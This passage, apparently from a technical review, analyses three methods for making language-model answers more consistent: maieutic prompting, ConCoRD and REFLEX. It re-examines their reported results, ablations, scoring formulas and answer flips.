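The main experiments replace the link weights with an NLI model, a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. This model classifies every ordered pair of statements in the tree, and each entailment or contradiction becomes a rule with weight 1. Jung and colleagues also tried using the NLI model's probabilities as weights, but a fixed weight worked better.

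The link weights connect an explanation only to the statement directly above it, but the NLI model can connect explanations on different branches, such as the claim that every war has a victor and the claim that some wars had none. The NLI model can also label a pair as neither entailment nor contradiction, and then the solver gets no rule for that pair. If it labeled the starship and Star Wars pair this way, the problem in the Kirk example would disappear.

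An NLI mistake can do a lot of damage, though. A belief weight cannot exceed 1, so one mistaken rule can outweigh almost any single belief.

The full tree for the war question seems to contain a mistake of this kind. One of GPT-3's explanations for "War cannot have a tie" was that for one side to win, the other side must lose. This is true, and GPT-3 consistently labeled it true, but it doesn't apply to wars that nobody wins. The solver marked it false anyway. It would do that only if some rule penalized marking it true, perhaps by linking it to the claim that war cannot have a tie, or by making it conflict with another explanation, that the Korean War ended in a draw. The solver reached the correct final answer, that war can have a tie, despite this error lower in the tree.

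### Results with GPT-3

Jung and colleagues used three sets of true-or-false questions. Com2Sense and CommonsenseQA 2.0 contain questions designed to mislead a model. CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things, as in the question of whether Harry Potter can teach someone to fly on a broomstick. The table gives accuracy on the development sets, the portions that researchers use while building a system.

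| Method, all with GPT-3 | Com2Sense | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Generated knowledge | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

Self-consistency takes a majority vote over the answers from many chains of thought. Generated knowledge prompting has the model write relevant facts first, then combines the answers the model gives with each fact. To make the comparison fair, Jung and colleagues gave both methods 20 explanations per question, slightly more than the largest possible tree. The amount of computation still differs, because a full tree also needs 36 true-or-false checks, two for each explanation, followed by runs of the NLI model and the solver.

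The researchers compared settings on the Com2Sense development set, but there is no sign that this inflated the score there, since accuracy on the separate test set was 75.0%. The method came close to T5-11B, a smaller model trained on each task, which scored 77.2% on Com2Sense, 68.5% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 89.5% on CREAK. Average accuracy on Com2Sense stayed around 72% when the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt or their order.

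### Paired questions

The Com2Sense test set consists of pairs of similar statements with opposite correct answers. Jung and colleagues illustrate such a pair with "Barack Obama only has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". Maieutic prompting got both statements right in 68.7% of pairs. UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained on the task, did so in 51.3%, although its accuracy on single statements was only a little lower (71.3%, against 75.0% for maieutic prompting).

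We can calculate from these figures how often each system contradicted itself. If 75.0% of single answers are right and both answers are right in 68.7% of pairs, exactly one is right in 2 × (75.0 − 68.7) = 12.6% of pairs. In those pairs, the system gave the same label to two statements that need opposite labels.

| Outcome for a pair | Maieutic prompting | UnifiedQA-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68.7% | 51.3% |
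| One right, so the answers conflict | 12.6% | 40.0% |
| Both wrong | 18.7% | 8.7% |

Maieutic prompting was far more consistent and got both answers in a pair right more often, but it also got both wrong about twice as often. A pair with two wrong answers is still consistent, so checking only for contradictions would miss these errors.

The method builds a separate tree for each statement in a pair, so it never compares the two statements. Jung and colleagues don't report pair scores for the other prompting methods, so it isn't clear how much of the consistency comes from the trees and how much from GPT-3.

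The paper does give such a comparison for CREAK's contrast set, which also pairs similar statements with opposite answers. Maieutic prompting scored 77.4% there, generated knowledge prompting 68.2% and the trained T5-11B 75.2%. The paper says that maieutic prompting's lead over the baselines widens substantially on paired questions. This is true for T5-11B, which was 4.3 points ahead of maieutic prompting on the ordinary CREAK questions but 2.2 points behind on the contrast set. However, the lead over generated knowledge prompting shrank slightly, from 9.8 points to 9.2.

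### Where the gain comes from

When Jung and colleagues removed the NLI model and went back to link weights, accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 65.6%. With link weights, the tree and solver improve on standard prompting by 7.5 points, and the NLI model adds another 6.9. Compared with self-consistency, the strongest form of voting they tried, the version without the NLI model leads by 4.2 points and the full version by 11.1, so more than half of the full version's lead depends on the NLI model.

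The paper calls the method "fully unsupervised", which is fair in that the method needs no training on the three sets of questions, only six worked examples in the prompt. But the NLI model was trained on many human-labelled sentence pairs, and without that model the method loses much of its lead.

The ablation doesn't show why the NLI model helps, because replacing the link weights changed both how the system judges a relation and which pairs of statements it judges. The improvement could come from dropping irrelevant explanations, from finding contradictions between branches, or from both. Running the NLI model only on each explanation and the statement directly above it would have separated these effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

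The size of the tree matters at least as much. Jung and colleagues varied the number of levels and, separately, the number of explanations sampled for each answer.

| Levels | Accuracy | | Explanations per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3 | | 1 | 62.4 |
| 2 | 72.5 | | 2 | 66.5 |
| 3 | 72.4 | | 3 | 72.5 |
| | | | 5 | 71.5 |
| | | | 10 | 72.1 |

With one level, the system still has the solver and up to six explanations, but it does no better than chain of thought (61.6%). The second level adds 11 points, perhaps because of the pruning. In a one-level tree, the system throws away every explanation that fails the negation test, and GPT-3 often fails such tests. A second level gives those branches another chance to reach a statement that the model judges consistently. Jung and colleagues don't report how many branches survive, so this is a guess.

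Growing the tree further brought nothing. They suggest that deeper explanations drift away from the topic and that additional samples mostly repeat earlier ones.

### Explanations behind wrong answers

Six researchers in language processing rated the explanations that the solver had marked true for 100 CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. They counted a question as fully factual only if every explanation marked true for it was factual.

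About 65% of the correctly answered questions had only factual explanations, but so did 43% of the incorrectly answered ones. Another 43% of the incorrectly answered questions had a mix of factual and non-factual explanations. The raters also judged whether the explanations clearly led to one of the answers. All of them did for 23% of the incorrectly answered questions, and none did for 34%.

In many cases, the system started from true statements and still got the answer wrong. Jung and colleagues attribute many of these errors to questions without a clear-cut answer. One example is the claim, labeled true in the dataset, that football's top division almost always contains the same clubs. The solver accepted that football has promotion and relegation, that many teams change division from year to year, and that many are relegated. It rejected the explanation that few clubs move between the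 Premier League and the division below, and marked the claim false.

Whether that is an error depends on what "almost always" means. Three of the Premier League's twenty clubs are relegated each season, so teams do change division, but most of the league stays the same. The statements the solver accepted are reasonable, and the weak step is inferring from relegation that the clubs are not almost always the same. A relation such as "contradiction" cannot express a difference of degree, and a better estimate of GPT-3's confidence in each statement would not have fixed this.

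### Limits and later tests

The method works only for questions with two possible answers, because it relies on arguing for "true" and for "false". In the slides, Welleck lists handling a more complex range of answers as a next step. One could turn a multiple-choice question into several true-or-false statements, but each would need its own tree.

Because maieutic prompting builds a separate tree for each question, it also does not check answers to different questions against each other. If the system is asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a sparrow has feet, its two answers can conflict. BeliefBank became more accurate as it stored more beliefs, whereas maieutic prompting starts over with every question.

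The system also never tests whether the model accepts the rules. A model may accept that Kirk is in Star Trek without accepting that this keeps him out of Star Wars, and many actors have worked in both series. The rule comes from the order in which the model wrote its sentences, or from a separately trained NLI model. As with BeliefBank, the solver may therefore be removing a conflict that does not exist among the base model's own answers. REFLEX, a later system, presents its rules to the model as questions.

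There seems to be no published test of maieutic prompting on GPT-4 or any later frontier model. In *Recursive-Reasoning*, Majhi reimplemented it with FLAN-T5, a family of smaller open models from Google. Accuracy ranged from 58.8% to 70.3% on Com2Sense and from 70.0% to 84.0% on CREAK, depending on the variant and the random seed. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, accuracy was between 48.0% and 52.0%, which is about the same as guessing. The original system with GPT-3 scored 60.7%. Majhi gives no scores for FLAN-T5 answering directly, so we can't tell from these figures whether the tree improved its answers.

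The gain on a newer model is hard to predict. GPT-3 began only a few points above guessing on Com2Sense, which left many errors to correct, and a stronger model would leave fewer. But Yoon and colleagues found in their tests that current models still have trouble with negation, so a negation test could still catch some of their unreliable explanations.

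## ConCoRD: relations inferred by a second model

In December 2022, Mitchell and colleagues presented ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection) as a way to do without BeliefBank's hand-checked rules. It uses an NLI model to link the answers to different questions, whereas maieutic prompting used one to link explanations for a single answer. A user supplies a base model, an NLI model and a batch of related questions, and a solver picks one answer to each question.

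On BeliefBank's statements about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the 770-million-parameter Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4. The solver reached only 86.2 when it used BeliefBank's own rules instead of an NLI model's predictions. This is surprising, because people had checked those rules, and the rules also produced many of the labels used for grading. On questions about pictures and on general-knowledge questions, the gains were between one and five points.

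### From questions to linked statements

The base model gives two candidate answers to each question about a picture and four to each general-knowledge question, and assigns every answer a probability. A small language model, which Mitchell and colleagues trained for this purpose, then turns each question-answer pair into a statement.

For yes-or-no questions, the system always writes the statement as if the answer were yes. "Is a poodle a river?" becomes "A poodle is a river" even if Macaw answered no. The solver records the "no" separately. With this phrasing, the NLI model does not need to interpret "not".

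The NLI model reads the statements in ordered pairs and picks the most likely relation for each pair. If it finds entailment in both directions, ConCoRD treats the two statements as equivalent. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements. BeliefBank has about 149 statements for each animal or plant, so comparing every pair in both orders takes about 22,000 NLI runs for each one. The solver needs much less time, on average under 4 milliseconds per question in this test.

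### Scoring a set of answers

ConCoRD gives every possible set of answers a score and looks for the set with the highest one. The score is a product of numbers called factors, and the network of statements and factors is a *factor graph*. If the base model gives an answer the probability p, choosing that answer multiplies the score by its odds:

answer factor = p / (1 − p)

An answer that the solver doesn't choose contributes a factor of 1. If the NLI model detects a relation with confidence r, then

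relation factor = 1 if the chosen answers respect the relation, and 1 − r if they break it

Where there are several candidates, any set with two answers to one question, or none, scores zero.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with questions about the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia. The base model's most probable answer to both is Tbilisi, which is right only for Georgia. The NLI model detects that the two resulting statements contradict each other. The paper's example has no numbers, so suppose that for Afghanistan the base model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45, and that for Georgia it gives Tbilisi 0.9 and Batumi 0.1. Suppose also that the NLI model's confidence in the contradiction is 0.9.

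| Afghanistan | Georgia | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 × 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 | 7.4 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.22 × 0.111 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.82 × 0.111 | 0.09 |

The solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. Without the contradiction, the two Tbilisis would have scored 11 and won.

The same arithmetic can make the answers worse. Suppose the base model were more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one, with Tbilisi at 0.9 and Kabul at 0.1 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi at 0.55 and Batumi at 0.45 for Georgia. The scores would be the same as before with the countries exchanged, so the solver would keep Tbilisi as the capital of Afghanistan and change Georgia's capital to Batumi, making both answers wrong.

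Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum of penalties, which a MaxSAT solver can handle. Keeping the contradiction then adds a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.3, and preferring Kabul to Tbilisi adds 0.4. These penalties have no upper limit. Keeping a contradiction detected with confidence 0.999 adds 6.9, so an NLI model that is very confident and wrong can override almost any answer. In the main version of maieutic prompting, by contrast, every relation had the same weight.

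The answer factors also count the base model's preference twice when a question has two candidates. In the example, the base model gives Tbilisi nine times the probability of Batumi for Georgia, but the factors are 9 and 1/9, a ratio of 81. This does limited harm because the next step rescales the factors.

### The trade-off and the threshold

To balance the base model's confidences against the relations, Mitchell and colleagues use a number β (beta) between 0 and 1:

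score = (product of answer factors)^β × (product of relation factors)^(1 − β)

At β = 1 the solver returns the base model's own answers, and at β = 0 it uses only the relations. The table above uses β = 0.5. In that example, the solver picks Kabul until β passes about 0.85, then goes back to Tbilisi for both answers.

The system discards any relation whose confidence is below a second number, the threshold λ (lambda). A threshold can be useful in cases like the capitals example, where the base model scored Tbilisi only slightly above Kabul. Without one, any contradiction with a confidence above 0.33 would have changed the answer, even if the NLI model was probably wrong about it.

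The best values varied widely between tasks. β was 0.75 to 0.80 on BeliefBank, 0.21 to 0.40 on the picture questions and 0.07 to 0.11 on the general-knowledge questions. When Mitchell and colleagues varied both numbers on the picture questions, they found a good β for almost any λ, but for some values of β no λ worked, so β needs more careful tuning than λ.

### Entailment correction and its formula

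With the factors as described, the solver can easily reject a belief that entails many others. Suppose Macaw accepts that a poodle is a dog, and the NLI model finds ten statements that follow from this, each with confidence 0.9. Macaw accepts eight of them and wrongly denies two. If the solver leaves those ten answers unchanged, keeping the belief breaks two relations and gives a factor of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Denying it breaks none and gives a factor of 1. The relations therefore favour denying it by 100 to 1, even though Macaw accepts most of the statements that follow from it.

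Mitchell and colleagues add an *entailment correction* to prevent this. A pair of statements gets the full factor of 1 only if both are true. Other combinations that satisfy the entailment get √(1 − r), which is about 0.32 here. Denying "dog" then gives 0.32 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.00001, so keeping it scores much higher. When all the confidences are equal, the correction works like a majority vote, so the relations favour denying a belief only if more than half of the statements it entails are false.

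That is the correction as the text explains it, but the formula in the paper does something else.

| "A poodle is a dog" | "A poodle has a tail" | Factor as printed | Factor that fits the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | √(1 − r) | 1 − r |
| false | true | √(1 − r) | √(1 − r) |
| false | false | 1 − r | √(1 − r) |

An entailment is broken only when the first statement is true and the second false. The formula that Mitchell and colleagues print instead gives the heaviest penalty when both are false. Suppose "a poodle is a fish" entails "a poodle has gills" with a confidence of 0.9. Correctly denying both then gets the lowest factor, 0.1, and wrongly accepting both gets the highest. This is probably a misprint, since swapping two entries gives the behaviour the text describes. Only the code could show which version produced the results.

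When two statements are both false, even the probable version favors accepting both over denying both. It assigns a factor of 1 if the solver accepts them and 0.32 if it correctly denies them, so only the base model's odds can prevent the mistake.

The correction helped in most cases. For the 3-billion-parameter Macaw, it raised F1 on BeliefBank from 88.6 to 93.1, more than half of ConCoRD's total gain for that model. The smaller Macaw gained only half a point. On the picture questions, three of the four combinations of base model and NLI model improved, but the fourth fell from 81.0% to 80.4%.

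### Results on three tasks

For the picture and general-knowledge questions, Mitchell and colleagues also calculated an upper bound, the score for always choosing the best of the base model's candidate answers. ConCoRD can't exceed this bound because it only chooses among those candidates.

| Task and measure | Base model | Alone | With ConCoRD | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank (F1) | Macaw, 770 million | 83.1 | 91.4 | – |
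| | Macaw, 3 billion | 85.5 | 93.1 | – |
| Picture questions (accuracy) | LXMERT | 65.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| | ViLT | 78.4 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Natural Questions (word-overlap F1) | T5-Small | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| | T5-Large | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| | T5-3B | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

The larger Macaw model gained nearly as much as the smaller one. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a hint that much larger models might benefit too, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for that.

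LXMERT and ViLT answer questions about images. The test, ConVQA, groups related questions about the same image, such as what colour a horse is and whether the horse is brown. ConCoRD closed about 30% of the gap to the upper bound for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT. The share of groups with every answer right rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT, against upper bounds of 57.2% and 69.0%. The paper calls this share "perfect consistency", but it is closer to a strict measure of accuracy, because it excludes groups whose answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

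On Natural Questions, ConCoRD compared answers with a source text instead of with answers to other questions. For each question, Mitchell and colleagues supplied a sentence from a document known to contain the answer and fixed it as true. The NLI model then compared this sentence with each of the base model's four candidate answers. For a question about the first capital city of Australia, the base model's top answer was Canberra, but ConCoRD changed it to Melbourne when given a sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital after 1901.

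ConCoRD gained less than two points even though it had a helpful sentence for every question. The candidate answers partly explain the small gain, since even perfect choices among T5-3B's four answers would have scored only 42.3. But ConCoRD closed only about a fifth of the gap to that score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the questions and documents are more complex than the statements in the other tests, and that the NLI models' training data may lack knowledge these questions require.

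### Good and bad flips

Mitchell and colleagues counted the good and bad flips for one base model on each task.

| Task | Base model | Good flips | Bad flips | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Macaw, 3 billion | 723 | 277 | 28% |
| Picture questions | LXMERT | 576 | 238 | 29% |
| Natural Questions | T5-3B | 168 | 69 | 29% |

On every task, more than a quarter of these flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the picture questions, ConCoRD still raised accuracy because it corrected more answers than it spoiled. It corrected about a quarter of LXMERT's roughly 2,300 wrong answers and spoiled about one in nineteen of its right ones.

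For BeliefBank, the F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors remained. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × true statements accepted / (2 × true statements accepted + errors)

The scores of 85.5 and 93.1, combined with the flip counts, imply that Macaw made between 720 and 980 errors before revision and that between 280 and 540 remained afterwards. The solver introduced 277 of the remaining errors, which is about half or more of them.

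The examples of bad flips on the picture questions have several causes. In one, the right answer, "sheet", was not one of the two candidates. In another, the system converted a question and answer badly, and the NLI model missed the relations that could have corrected "background" to "buildings". Sometimes LXMERT's high confidence in a wrong answer led the solver to change a right one, as in the exchanged capitals. In one case the "wrong" answer was "sky" where the dataset had "in sky", so at least one flip counted as bad was harmless.

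### Simpler ways to use the same relations

Before ConCoRD, some of its future co-authors tried NLI models on BeliefBank in student projects that Mitchell mentored. In *Improving Logical Consistency in Pre-Trained Language Models using Natural Language Inference*, Agarwal, Tew and Tzen compared a MaxSAT solver with a more cautious method. The cautious method scores each of Macaw's answers by combining Macaw's confidence with the support or opposition that the NLI model finds in the other answers. It then flips the lowest-scoring answer, recalculates the scores, and repeats up to seven times per batch of 100 statements.

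| Method | Good flips | Bad flips | Net correction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious method | 446 | 39 | 407 | 85.8% |
| MaxSAT solver | 721 | 304 | 417 | 89.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues judged the cautious method better on accuracy, and its F1 was slightly higher (83.3 against 82.9). The two methods got nearly the same number of answers right, but the solver changed more than twice as many answers, and about 30% of its flips were bad, compared with 8% for the cautious method. The solver's extra flips made the answers more consistent but barely more accurate. The cautious method is the better choice for a user who minds losing a correct answer more than keeping a contradiction.

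In *LIQMA*, a second project, Liu, Yang and Ng also found that a MaxSAT solver left fewer contradictions than most simpler rules but was less accurate than some of them. That comparison is hard to rely on because, as their report describes the solver, a contradiction detected with confidence 0.9 received a weight of 0.1, so the contradictions detected most confidently carried the smallest penalties. Liu and colleagues also note that an NLI model's relations may not match BeliefBank's rules, so the best set of answers by one standard may not be the best by the other. This applies to ConCoRD as well.

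### Why inferred relations beat the given rules

Mitchell and colleagues ran the solver on BeliefBank twice, once with the NLI model's relations and once with the dataset's own rules, called the *gold constraints*. They measured consistency against the gold constraints both times.

| | Macaw, 770 million: F1 | Consistency | Macaw, 3 billion: F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 83.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
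| Gold constraints | 86.2 | 93.4 | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| Inferred relations | 91.4 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 94.7 |

For the smaller Macaw, the gold constraints gave slightly higher consistency but an F1 more than five points lower. Mitchell and colleagues call the F1 result surprising and suggest that, on this dataset, detecting and filtering relations may work better than "rigid adherence" to connections specified in advance.

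This explanation doesn't fit the figures very well. The solver did not adhere rigidly to BeliefBank's gold constraints, since its answers still broke more than 6% of the applicable ones. For the larger Macaw, answers chosen with inferred relations broke fewer gold constraints than answers chosen with the gold constraints themselves. That could happen if the gold constraints had too little weight relative to Macaw's confidence. The paper reports β and λ only for the inferred relations, so we can't tell how carefully the gold-constraint version was tuned.

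Filtering out false rules should also help little here. Kassner and colleagues inferred many of the labels from the rules, so the grading favours the gold constraints, yet those constraints still scored lower than the inferred relations.

Coverage seems a more likely explanation, though this is conjecture. BeliefBank's exclusion rules cover only closely related kinds, so there may be no rule against a poodle being both a dog and a bathroom. The NLI model compares every pair of statements about the poodle, including pairs that no rule covers. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar real case, in which Macaw answered that an American bison is a country, with a probability of 0.81, perhaps because of the word "American". Comparing this answer with the others about bison was enough to reverse it.

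The gold constraints may also omit BeliefBank's backward rules. These rules need an "or", as in "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or ...", but Mitchell and colleagues describe each gold constraint as a link from one statement to one other. If the backward rules were missing, the solver could avoid violations by denying true statements, which would lower F1.

Two runs that the paper does not report would have helped distinguish between these explanations. One would restrict the NLI model to pairs for which BeliefBank has a rule, and the other would use both sets of relations together.

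### Which relations and which NLI model

Mitchell and colleagues also removed each kind of relation in turn and retuned the system. The table gives F1 for BeliefBank and accuracy for the picture questions.

| Base model | Alone | Both relations | Contradiction only | Entailment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw, 770 million | 83.1 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 82.7 |
| Macaw, 3 billion | 85.5 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 91.7 |
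| LXMERT | 65.6 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ViLT | 78.4 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

For the smaller Macaw, contradictions produced most of the gain, and entailments alone left it slightly worse than no revision. For the larger Macaw, the reverse was true. Both models answered the same questions, so the difference must come from their answers and confidences or from the tuning. The paper does not explain it. On Natural Questions, the choice of relation type made a difference of at most 0.3 points.

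This also complicates the coverage explanation. Missing exclusion rules would explain the result with the smaller Macaw model, which depended mainly on contradictions, but they explain the result with the larger model less well. The gap between inferred and gold relations was also smaller with the larger model, at 2.6 points instead of 5.2.

The choice of NLI model mattered more on some tasks than on others. Mitchell and colleagues compared a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI with RoBERTa and ALBERT-XXL models trained on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool such models.

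| NLI model | BeliefBank (Macaw, 3 billion) | Picture questions (LXMERT) | Natural Questions (T5-3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ANLI | 93.1 | 70.6 | 34.4 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 91.8 | 70.6 | 34.6 |
| ALBERT-XXL, ANLI | 89.2 | 68.9 | 35.1 |

ConCoRD gained 3.7 points on BeliefBank with ALBERT and 7.6 with the best RoBERTa model, but ALBERT was the best of the three NLI models on Natural Questions. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that systems like ConCoRD would improve automatically as NLI models improved, but they concede that it is not obvious what makes an NLI model suitable for a particular task.

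### The labelled data behind the method

Mitchell and colleagues stress that ConCoRD needs no training of the base model or the NLI model, "only a small validation set" for tuning. The set was small for BeliefBank (1,072 labelled statements) and Natural Questions (1,576 questions), but for the picture questions it contained 123,746, about eighteen times as many as the test set. Two numbers can be tuned on far less data than that, but the method still needs some labelled answers. The best β ranged from 0.07 to 0.80, so a user with a new kind of question and no labelled answers would have little basis for choosing it, and would also have to guess which NLI model to use and whether to apply the entailment correction.

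ConCoRD also uses a third model, which turns questions and answers into statements. Mitchell and colleagues did train this one, using about 61,000 examples from an existing collection and half of BeliefBank's labelled facts. They used the other half to decide when to stop training. BeliefBank's test questions came from these same facts, so the model had already processed test questions together with their correct answers.

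This overlap probably did little to inflate the scores. At test time, the converter always receives "yes" as the answer to a BeliefBank question. If it had memorised that a poodle is not a river, it might have written "A poodle is not a river" instead of the required "A poodle is a river", and the relations for that sentence would then have pushed the solver towards the wrong answer. The overlap more plausibly helped by making the converter familiar with BeliefBank's phrasing, so it may have written cleaner sentences than it would for an unfamiliar set of questions. Its accuracy against the reference sentences was only 62.8% across the whole validation set, which came mostly from the other collection, although some of the differences were as slight as a singular for a plural.

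### Why the scores do not line up with BeliefBank's

ConCoRD's F1 of 91.4 isn't comparable with the 86.6 that Kassner and colleagues reached with rules and feedback, because Macaw's starting F1 was about fourteen points lower in their study. Agarwal and colleagues, who sampled batches with a more even mix of true and false statements, measured a starting F1 of 78.7, between those of the other two studies.

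The released dataset that Mitchell and colleagues used has 12,636 facts, 111 more than Kassner and colleagues describe. Those extra facts are far too few to explain a difference of fourteen points. The wording of the questions may explain more of it, though neither study tests this. Mitchell and colleagues used templates such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?", and Tafjord and Clark had shown how much Macaw's probabilities depend on the form of a question.

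Another problem is that the consistency scores are based on different collections of rules. Kassner and colleagues describe 2,612 rules, while Mitchell and colleagues count 4,060 in the released data. The same answers could satisfy 96% of one collection and a different share of the other.

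## REFLEX: higher consistency with unchanged accuracy

REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) described in *Language Models with Rationality*, uses the base model both to generate the rules and to check whether they hold. ConCoRD instead takes its relations from a second model. In REFLEX, the base model generates premises for each possible answer, then premises for those premises, and a MaxSAT solver revises the resulting network of beliefs. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points and accuracy hardly changed.

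### Growing the belief graph

The base model is Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) trained it to write premises that would entail a given statement, to score whether a statement is true, and to score whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. Premises and inferences are scored separately because an argument can have a false premise or an invalid inference. One example is the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false. The training data included 7,013 premises and 3,391 inferences from arguments for wrong answers, labelled by crowdworkers.

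REFLEX first turns each answer option into a statement. For a question about what heating ice does, the correct option becomes "Heating ice will leave a puddle." Entailer scores this statement, and a small model generates its negation. Entailer then generates premises for the statement, here "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "Melting will result in a puddle", and scores the step from the premises to the statement. REFLEX repeats the process for the negation and for each premise, down to a depth of five.

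Kassner and colleagues call the result a *belief graph*. It typically contains hundreds of statements for a single question. The solver takes less than a millisecond, but building the graph takes about ten seconds if as many calls as possible run in parallel, and several minutes if they run one after another.

Unlike maieutic prompting, REFLEX asks the model whether it accepts each rule. It also puts all the options in the same graph, so evidence for one option can count against another.

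### Three kinds of constraint

The solver works with these constraints:

- If all the premises of an argument are true, its conclusion is true.
- Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.
- At least one of the options is true, and preferably only one.

The solver must accept at least one option, but it can break any other constraint and incur a penalty. As in the earlier systems, it tries to minimize the total penalty for overridden beliefs and broken constraints.

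Entailer's raw scores cluster near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues rescale them. If Entailer holds a belief with confidence c and accepts an inference with confidence r, then

cost of overriding the belief = e^(9(c − 1))

cost of breaking the rule = 1.02 × e^(36(r − 1))

| Raw confidence | Overriding a belief | Breaking a premise rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
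| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

An inference that Entailer scores at 0.90 therefore has almost no influence, and rules at the edge of the graph have even less. Accepting both a statement and its negation, or denying both, carries a penalty of 1.10, which is slightly more than the penalty for overriding any single belief. The penalty for accepting two options is 0.98.

REFLEX ignores the negation constraint when the scores of a statement and its negation are within 0.3 of each other. This is meant to exclude uncertain cases, but as described it also excludes the clearest contradictions, in which Entailer accepts both with equal confidence.

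### Heating ice

Entailer at first got the ice question wrong. It rated the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle as false, although it rated both premises as true and the inference from them as valid. It also rated the negation of that statement as false.

The paper gives no confidences for this example, so suppose that Entailer assigns confidence 0.99 to "heating melts ice", 0.98 to "melting results in a puddle", and 0.99 to the inference. Suppose it also labels "will leave a puddle" false with confidence 0.60 and "will not leave a puddle" false with confidence 0.95. Leaving the other two options aside, the main choices are as follows.

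| Choice | What it costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | the premise rule and the negation constraint | 1.81 |
| Accept "will leave a puddle" | that belief | 0.03 |
| Accept "will not leave a puddle" | that belief and the premise rule | 1.35 |
| Deny that melting results in a puddle | that belief and the negation constraint | 1.94 |

The solver labels "heating ice will leave a puddle" as true, which is the right answer. The flip adds little penalty because the rescaling gives a low-confidence belief so little weight.

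### Rejecting a rule

Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Entailer once inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement. Suppose it assigns confidence 0.99 and 0.95 to the two premises, and 0.99 to the conclusion being false. If it scores the inference at 0.95, the penalty for breaking the rule is 0.17, far less than the penalty for changing any of the beliefs, so the solver keeps the beliefs and REFLEX deletes the rule.

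If Entailer's confidence in the rule were 0.99, the penalty for breaking it would be 0.71, and the solver would instead deny that breathing is a kind of movement, for a penalty of 0.64. Rejecting bad rules therefore depends on Entailer assigning them somewhat lower confidence.

REFLEX gives each premise rule a separate weight, which it takes from the model whose beliefs the solver is revising, whereas BeliefBank gave all its forward rules the same weight.

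### Results

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on EntailmentBank and OBQA, which contain science questions, and on QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency: Entailer | Consistency: REFLEX | Accuracy: Entailer | Accuracy: REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
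| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX answered about two more questions correctly on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy rose more, from 78.6% to 81.8%, on the EntailmentBank questions that the researchers used to tune nine numerical settings, including those in the cost formulas. Most of this gain disappeared on the test questions. The paper describes the tests as zero-shot, meaning that the system had no training on the datasets. This is true of OBQA and QuaRTz, but Entailer's training data included EntailmentBank's training questions.

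The consistency score is the same as for BeliefBank, except that Entailer generated most of the rules. A rule that the solver rejects counts as a violation even when the rejection is correct, so 100% would not be the ideal score.

### Why accuracy stayed flat

The consistency score covers the whole graph, whereas accuracy depends only on which options the solver accepts. A graph has about 80 constraints, so if all of them applied, the EntailmentBank scores would mean about ten violations per question before revision and three afterwards. Many of the repaired violations could be several steps away from the options, and repairing them could leave the answer unchanged.

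A test on the tuning questions fits this explanation. Consistency there rose from 87.5% to 96.1% with all three kinds of constraint, but only to 90.4% when the solver ignored the negation constraints. It reached 93.8% without the premise rules and 95.8% without the constraint on the options. Much of the improvement therefore came from resolving conflicts between statements and their negations, which can occur anywhere in the graph. Resolving them adds no new fact about the question. The paper does not report how these changes affected accuracy.

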